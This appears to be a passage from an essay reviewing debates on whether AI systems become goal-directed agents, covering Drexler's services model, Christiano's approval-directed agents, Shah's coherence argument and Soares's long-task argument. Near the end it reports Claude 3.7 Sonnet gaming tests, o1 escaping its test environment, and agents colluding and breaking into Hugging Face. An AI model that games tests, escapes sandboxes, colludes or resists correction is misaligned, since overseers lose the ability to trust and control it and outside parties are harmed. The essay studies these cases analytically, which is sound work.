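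The example also shows where the model is weakest. Somebody has to coordinate the stages for two years, deal with a bankrupt contractor and decide whether a delay justifies a redesign. If the company gives this job to a service with authority over the $200 million, the service is bounded by a deadline and a budget. But it also has many of the single agent's reasons to acquire influence, at least until the factory opens, so a two-year limit provides less protection than a one-hour limit.

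### What a single agent would add

Drexler argued that buyers pay for results, and that no particular result requires every ability at once. An army wants missiles that hit their targets, and a firm wants designs that work. Neither has an obvious reason to pay extra for one machine that can do both and also improve itself, particularly if that machine is harder to build and control.

One premise of the incentive argument is that people slow down decisions. Drexler agreed that this matters when decisions must be made quickly, and he expected competition to favour AI control of missile defence and financial trading. He saw strategy as different because it unfolds slowly and the stakes are higher. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader who is short of time can choose among them in seconds. The approved plan can include instant responses to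 specific events. Drexler also expected senior people to keep their authority because they would not want to give it up.

This covers the two ends of the scale better than the middle. A large firm makes thousands of decisions a week about prices, refunds and hiring. Each is too small for a senior manager, and together they amount to the firm's strategy.

Drexler gave a more detailed answer about research itself, where Gwern's use of Amdahl's law would suggest that any human step eventually limits the speed of the whole process. He distinguished three roles for people. Participants do some of the work, so the rest of it must wait for them. Guides set objectives and judge results, and monitors watch for danger. Guidance and monitoring can happen alongside the work, so they need not delay it. Monitoring this way helps only if people notice a problem before it causes harm. Drexler thought relying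 on it was safer in basic research, which produces algorithms and training methods, than in applications that affect the public directly.

Like Grace, Drexler proposed scoring each plan from an AI adviser as if the client will follow it. He also warned of a problem her example did not cover. If several companies compete for users, the most popular adviser may be the one that tells people what they like to hear, even though nobody designed it to manipulate them.

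Part of Drexler's economic reply is true by definition. A comprehensive set of services includes any service a general agent could provide, so he could say that anyone who thinks the agent offers something extra has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. But this definition does not show whether a collection of services would be as cheap and as good as one system.

### The critics of 2019

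McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, took the report's main purpose to be replacing the way of thinking that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had promoted. Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), similarly said the core idea was to look at how people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will eventually appear.

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he found the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. He broadly agreed that AI services would surpass people in many areas before any single system surpassed them in all. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would then converge into something like one goal-directed agent. Even if the model described the first stage correctly, it might be a poor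 guide to the period when AI became truly dangerous.

One reason to expect convergence is that things can get lost when work passes between services. Suppose a project involves 20 handovers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing something important. About 18 percent of such projects would suffer at least one loss, and with 100 handovers about 63 percent would. A single system that keeps track of the whole project would avoid some of these losses. Drexler could reply that separate parts are easier to check, and that he never required them to be crude or isolated. If checks caught nine in ten losses, the figure for 100 handovers would fall to about 10 percent. A buyer would have to weigh the price of the checks against the risk of trusting one system.

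Another reason is that a general learner may beat a collection of specialists. Drexler strongly doubted this. When someone at his London talk asked whether a system that combined general learning with competence at everything would be more useful, he answered that training one system on everything in the world, with a single objective, didn't seem to him a coherent idea. He asked what reward would teach organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. His report did contain some early evidence for the other side. Google had trained one translation network on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters than it used for a single pair, and the network's quality was reasonably close to that of the best separate networks.

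Finally, people may assemble services into an agent on purpose. Drexler conceded that services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he thought that people would probably do so "unless actively prevented", because so many want to. A later reader gave the commercial reason that an economy can reward people for extracting money as well as for producing things. An agent that earns money by any available means, with little supervision, is therefore worth a great deal to its owner even if the rest of the economy has no need of it. Another reader thought military AI especially risky, since armies have strong reasons to get ahead and could probably find workable measures of success for an agent to pursue.

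Drexler replied that he expected such agents to appear in a world that already had very capable services for planning, surveillance and defence, so a hostile agent would have no great advantage. In London he said that a plan to take over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, probably at the first attempt, and that an intelligent planner would advise against it. This is reassuring if defenders get the best services first and use them well, but much less so if one company or state is far ahead, or if the services themselves have begun to converge as Ngo expected.

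### After language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Large language models soon became awkward evidence on his question about chemistry and Greek, because training one network only to predict the next word taught it a good deal of both, though not how to play tennis. Drexler had claimed in the report that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path", because developers would remove abilities that a task doesn't need. By 2026 the same model could translate a letter, write a program and suggest a driving route, and companies thought it was worth paying for the abilities they didn't use.

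Four years after the report, some readers who still agreed with much of it thought it had missed how one broadly trained model could be the basis for many services. Others saw a trend towards one huge system and thought Yudkowsky's expectations had held up better. Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model of how people would develop and organise AI fitted the new reality quite well.

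Drexler has a reasonable case. He argued in his report that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow task. A language model translating a letter is a good example. Companies train a model centrally, release a fixed version, and run many copies on separate jobs with limits on time and cost. Claude Code is an agent in his sense, and it works for a client on a task that ends. Using a general model does not require it to have a long-range aim.

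Drexler had hoped that a service would be safe partly because it couldn't do anything else. The critics were right that the components would be general models, which weakens some of that protection. When the same model provides every service, the limits come from instructions, permissions and budgets, which users can loosen without any new training, as many users of Claude Code have done.

Shared models also make it harder for services to check each other. Drexler argued that AI systems would have difficulty colluding if there were many of them, with different histories, information and objectives, so that any one critic could expose a bad proposal. Suppose each of three critics detects a dangerous flaw 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases. If they are copies of one model and miss the same flaws, they all miss it in 20 percent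 of cases, however many copies the company adds.

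## Whether capable systems must pursue goals of their own

Drexler expected AI services to drive cars and trade shares without a person approving each move, but he denied that they would need long-range aims. These views are compatible because the prediction that tools will become agents can mean either that AI systems will act without approval or that they will pursue outcomes of their own, even when their users want something else.

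A system that pursues its own outcome is more dangerous than one that merely acts without approval. If a system acting without approval does harm by mistake, a user who notices can correct it. A system pursuing its own outcome has a reason to prevent the correction, because a corrected system would stop bringing that outcome about. Preventing correction is an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other aim. Gaining resources is another.

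Most of the arguments from 2013 to 2018 support only the first meaning. Traders and armies gain by removing slow approvals, but they gain nothing from software with aims of its own. A user who runs a tool in a loop also supplies the goal. Armstrong argues that the tool becomes an agent for whatever goal its user stated, so the danger comes from stating it badly. Gwern's evidence on learning mostly concerns systems that choose their own data or moves. It comes closer to supporting the second meaning in cases where developers train a system on the later results of its actions, as YouTube did. Only Bostrom's argument about hidden search and Yudkowsky's about daemons directly support the claim that a system will pursue something nobody asked for.

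### Etzioni and Brooks

In late 2014, two well-known AI researchers rejected fears about AI, and both relied on some version of this distinction. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department, quotes the main lines of Etzioni's article. He wrote that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", and he compared the idea that AI will start doing what it wants, for its own purposes, to the idea that a calculator will start making its own calculations.

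The comparison mixes the two meanings. A calculator connected to a timer can start its own calculations, but it still has no purposes. Etzioni was right that intelligence brings neither autonomy nor purposes automatically. But Omohundro and Gwern had predicted that people would add autonomy because it is useful, and the comparison doesn't address that prediction.

In a 2017 lecture at Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni used AlphaGo as an example of intelligence without autonomy, calling it a fancy calculator for analysing Go positions that doesn't even know that it has won. He thought people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because the intelligence they know best is human, and humans have both. This is a plausible explanation of the mistake, but AlphaGo is an awkward example. It chooses every move for its effect on winning, so it is goal-directed, though only on the Go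 board. The dispute is about how far a capable system's goals will extend, whether to one game, one job or the whole world.

Etzioni also pointed out that the programs of 2014 couldn't pass fourth-grade science tests. That was a good reason to think the danger was distant, but it doesn't bear on whether intelligence and goals are separate. Just over ten years later, DeepSeek's model solved most of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition.

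Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* on Robohub in 2014, a month before Etzioni's article. He suggested that the Roomba might have more "volition and intention" than any other robot. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and circles over a patch of floor until it stops detecting dirt. The Roomba acts without approval, so it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, yet it doesn't know that people or houses exist.

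Brooks took the first kind of agent for granted but denied that the second was coming. He argued that deep learning can teach a machine to recognise cats but gives it no "intent" or overarching goals. A malevolent AI would also need a deep understanding of people and the dexterity to outmanipulate them. He thought such an AI was probably centuries away, and that with spectacular luck researchers might build AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

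Brooks's argument has two weaknesses. First, Bostrom and Omohundro did not predict malevolence. A search could take over computers to improve its chance of success without any ill will, and it would not need a body if it could hire people to do physical work. Second, Brooks gave good reason to doubt his own estimate that human-level AI is centuries away. He cited a study by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 predictions, in which experts did no better than non-experts and tended to say it was 15 to 25 years away, and he concluded that nobody knows.

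### Approval-directed agents

In a 2014 blog post, which also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano tried to design a system that would act by itself without pursuing outcomes. In his design, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

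A goal-directed system chooses actions by their consequences. Suppose Arthur could flatter Hugh so skilfully that Hugh would give top marks to everything Arthur did afterwards. A system built to collect as many high ratings as possible would flatter him. Arthur would not, because he chooses each action only by how Hugh would rate that action, and Hugh would rate the flattery badly.

Arthur can still contribute to long projects, because Hugh takes consequences into account when he rates an action. But this means that Arthur's decisions are limited by what Hugh can judge. If Arthur sees a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder, he won't play it. Christiano suggested several ways around this:

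- The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many agents while he is on the beach, and Arthur can estimate what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought.
- Hugh can rate small decisions, such as which chess positions to examine next, instead of the final move. If he judges each small step well, the whole system can become much cleverer than he is.
- Arthur can help Hugh choose a better overseer for a more powerful successor, and people can repeat this step.

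Hugh has to rate Arthur's actions carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should rate caution highly even when it proves unnecessary. If turning back always earns, say, 0.995, Arthur turns back.

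Christiano's main argument for approval-directed agents was that they fail gently. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, becomes a sloppy worker and people soon notice. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error and resist repair. An approval-directed agent will also change its own design, or its overseer, whenever Hugh would approve.

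Christiano worried that such a system might acquire goals anyway. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and he may run one because it helps him predict well. He would then be pursuing an outcome inside his own reasoning, much like Bostrom's search manager. Christiano answered that Arthur can choose his calculations by approval too, running one because Hugh would rate that choice highly. At the lowest level, the program executes its next instruction, as any program does. Christiano still called this probably the most important open question about the design, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

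The Arbital text also describes a method that would probably not yield such an agent, in which developers treat possible agents as black boxes, test their behaviour and keep the best ones. Developers would have little data on approval and no control over how the agents worked inside, and an agent that earned approval in every test might not seek it elsewhere. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would build a whole AI this way, but training large neural networks has turned out to resemble this search more than he expected. So Arthur's design remains a good example of an agent without long-range goals, but developers have no reliable way to check that a trained network works like Arthur.

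### What the coherence theorems imply

In December 2018, Shah addressed a more abstract argument, based on several theorems that link rational choice to utility functions. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

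The usual defence of the conditions is that people who violate them lose money. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They have spent three pennies and again hold an apple.

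From this, some people concluded that superintelligent AI must be dangerous. They reasoned that it would notice and fix any such mistake before humans could exploit it, so it would look to humans like a maximiser of expected utility. A powerful maximiser whose utility function is slightly wrong might then cause a catastrophe. Shah thought that Yudkowsky's writings gave readers this impression. One reviewer thought Yudkowsky meant only that a system which already has goals should pursue them by maximising expected utility.

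Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function can assign values to whole histories of what happened. For example, a faulty robot might be able to wait or twitch in each of two seconds, but always wait in the first and twitch in the second. Its behaviour maximises a function that gives one point for waiting in the first second and one for twitching in the second.

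| First second | Second second | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Twitch | 2 |
| Wait | Wait | 1 |
| Twitch | Twitch | 1 |
| Twitch | Wait | 0 |

The robot always gets 2, the highest possible score, so it maximises this function. But it has no aim, and nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist repair. If all behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, learning that a system maximises one does not help predict what it will do.

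The construction needs one correction if the robot's actions can affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot could run for ten extra seconds by departing from the pattern and twitching in the first second. It would lose one point and gain ten, so the faulty behaviour would no longer score highest. A researcher who had co-written a paper with the same construction pointed out that the remedy is to give the robot no more points after its first departure from the pattern.

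The fruit trader's choices also make sense if preferences can apply to whole histories. Someone who likes an apple at breakfast, a cherry at noon and a banana in the evening will happily pay three pennies a day to repeat the same three trades. This looks foolish only if we assume that the time of day doesn't matter to them.

The theorems do rule things out if utility depends only on the final state of the world. For example, suppose a robot can always move between rooms A and B but stays in whichever room it starts in. Staying in A implies that A is at least as good as B, and staying in B implies the reverse, so no utility function that prefers one room can explain this behaviour. But the theorems give no reason to expect that an AI will care about final states, so that has to be argued separately.

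*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* looks for a definition of coherence precise enough to test in simple simulated worlds. Its first obstacle is much like Shah's first premise, since every pattern of behaviour is optimal for some reward.

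A more promising connection lies in how an imperfect agent changes over time. Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that being coherent differs from merely looking coherent from outside, and that there are pressures towards being coherent. A system that cares about its pennies and realises it has paid three to get its own apple back has a reason to change its preferences. This is a good reply for systems that already care about some outcomes, but it gives less reason to expect a system like the twitching robot to start caring.

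Alex Turner studied rewards chosen at random. He proved that, for most of them, the best far-sighted behaviour keeps many final states within reach, which usually means gaining power. Twitching is the best behaviour for some rewards, but these are rare. His result suggests that instrumental goals are common among systems that maximise a reward well. But it doesn't show that a trained system will maximise a reward well, and developers don't choose rewards at random.

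The debate was still going in 2026. A commenter on Shah's post objected that developers train AI in environments that grade later outcomes, so training removes any tendency to run around in circles, as evolution did in animals. Another replied that this adds the premise Shah had said was missing, that outcomes matter to the system. The argument needs that premise before it can conclude that competence makes the system dangerous. Both commenters thought training could make the premise true. Shah had always allowed for this, and wrote that his post was meant to show only that the case for danger depends on facts about how people build AI, because the mathematics alone cannot establish it.

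### Why people may build goal-directed systems anyway

In a follow-up, Shah considered the fact that humans have goals and want machines that help achieve them. He noted that this is a reason for the person and the machine together to be goal-directed, but the machine itself need not be. A person could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan only for that day. Shah didn't claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day. And if the machine were much more intelligent than the person, the person would be tempted to leave it nearly all the decisions.

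Systems that pursue goals can also find solutions that no person would think of. Shah's example was move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games, and he knew of few other methods that let AI exceed human performance. He considered this a good argument for building such systems, but thought their dangers justified a search for alternatives, such as a system that learns how people reason and then reasons for longer than they could.

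His third reason was that reinforcement learning seemed the likeliest route to AI that exceeds human performance, and its mathematical objective is to maximise reward for the rest of time. In practice, the systems of 2018 mostly repeated whatever had worked before. They also trained in episodes, or separate practice runs, so Shah expected them to care only about the current run. A commenter doubted this, because a system that has learned to value something in one run may not have learned to ignore it in later ones. Shah answered that a system which spent a run earning money for later ones would score nothing in that run, so training would weed it out. But training weeds out caring about later runs only if it lowers a system's score. A system that had no chance to prepare for later runs would score the same whether it cared about them or not.

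Another commenter added reasons people might want machines with explicit goals. Groups that distrust each other could build a machine with an agreed goal that all of them could check, and customers might prefer such a machine to one controlled by a distant stranger.

Shah's example of an agent without goals was a system that imitates people. Wei Dai objected that an imitator of a goal-directed person has to do the same kind of thinking to predict what that person would do in a new situation. Shah partly agreed but pointed to a difference. Suppose an assistant helps someone pursue X. If the person switches to Y and the assistant switches too, it was never pursuing X itself and has no reason to protect X from the person's change of mind.

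That is probably the most useful way to tell whether a goal is the system's own. It also explains why Shah thought the source of the danger mattered. If mathematics forced every superintelligence to have a goal, people could only try to make it a good one, but if people put the goal there, they could build something else instead. Shah discussed such alternatives in his next post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). He later wrote that plain reinforcement learning had come to seem more likely to produce powerful AI than he had thought, which made him consider goal-directed systems more likely too.

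### Long tasks

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in 2023 that a system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks must want things, in the sense that it behaves as if it does, whatever its developers intend. He wrote that imagining such success without the wanting was imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

The argument is that long tasks go wrong in ways nobody can foresee. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each with a 2 percent chance that something unexpected blocks the plan. A system that only follows its original instructions finishes about 2 percent of such projects, while one that gets around nine in ten obstacles finishes about 67 percent. The second system has to keep track of the intended result and look for another way whenever the first one fails. Anyone who selects systems for finishing long projects therefore selects for persistence.

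Soares's argument is convincing, and it explains why Christiano's and Shah's alternatives may struggle to compete. But it shows only that the system must keep working around obstacles until the job ends. A builder works around a late delivery and a broken crane, yet stops caring about the house when the client cancels it. It takes a further argument to show that the system will object to its job being cancelled.

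One reader asked Soares for a prediction that would distinguish his view from others. The reader thought there was a 70 percent chance that, by December 2025, AI could write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, the reader thought there was an 85 percent chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The reader expected most apparent agency to come from the surrounding software, which prompts a model to plan, criticise its plan and carry it out.

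Another participant objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", and that this accounted for almost all of the disagreement. A third defined a tool as a system that has no unconditional preferences about the world outside its task and whose behaviour, sampled at random, almost never includes resisting correction while pursuing something hard. A calculator meets this definition even when it is part of a larger system that doesn't. A language model trained only to predict text may meet it too.

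### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Soares and Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2025 in a book and its online supplement, which includes *Aren't AIs just tools?* on If Anyone Builds It. They wrote that companies grow AI instead of crafting it, so engineers can't make a model docile just by wanting it to be. They also wrote that models tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

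One of Soares and Yudkowsky's cases is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic's documentation says that the model occasionally made programs pass their tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Users wanted working code, but Soares and Yudkowsky's explanation is that training rewards a model for cheating whenever nobody catches it. The sorting program that always returned an empty list also passed its test by cheating, and it had no goals, so this kind of cheating is weak evidence of goals. Hiding the cheating would be stronger evidence. Some users reported that the model had moved its hard-coded answers to other files, but these reports are anecdotes, and nobody established why the model did it.

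The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also describes an OpenAI model, o1, breaking out of its test environment to fix a broken test. No one had told it to leave, so it showed the kind of persistence Soares predicted, while working on a task people had given it.

The supplement also argues that longer tasks require more initiative, and cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that GPT-4 had a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 a task that takes 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. Models therefore became much better at the kind of work Soares thought required wanting. The figures don't show whether their goals also grew, because METR sets each task and records only whether the model completes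 it.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The 2026 commenter under Shah's post cited this attack as a sign that training on outcomes produces systems that pursue outcomes coherently.

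The attack is strong evidence that capable systems will work around obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. It is weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own, since a test had given them a reason to care about the score. Whether or not the goals were their own, the agents broke into Hugging Face, so a goal that covers one test can evidently cause serious harm outside it. The examples of Etzioni's calculator and Brooks's Roomba give no reason to expect this.

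Experiments could distinguish between the two explanations better than incidents do. Researchers could change a system's instructions halfway through a long task. A system that pursues whatever its user wants should drop the old aim, as Shah's assistant does, while one with its own goal should finish the old work anyway or interfere with the new instructions. They could also give the same system many unrelated jobs and check whether it keeps favouring one outcome, such as gaining access to more computers, even when this makes the job go worse. Running one model inside several kinds of software would help show whether the persistence comes from the model or from the software that prompts it.

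If a system failed these tests, that would be good evidence for Soares and Yudkowsky's argument. Passing would be less reassuring as systems improve, because a system that had its own goal and recognised the test would have a reason to follow the new instructions until the test was over.
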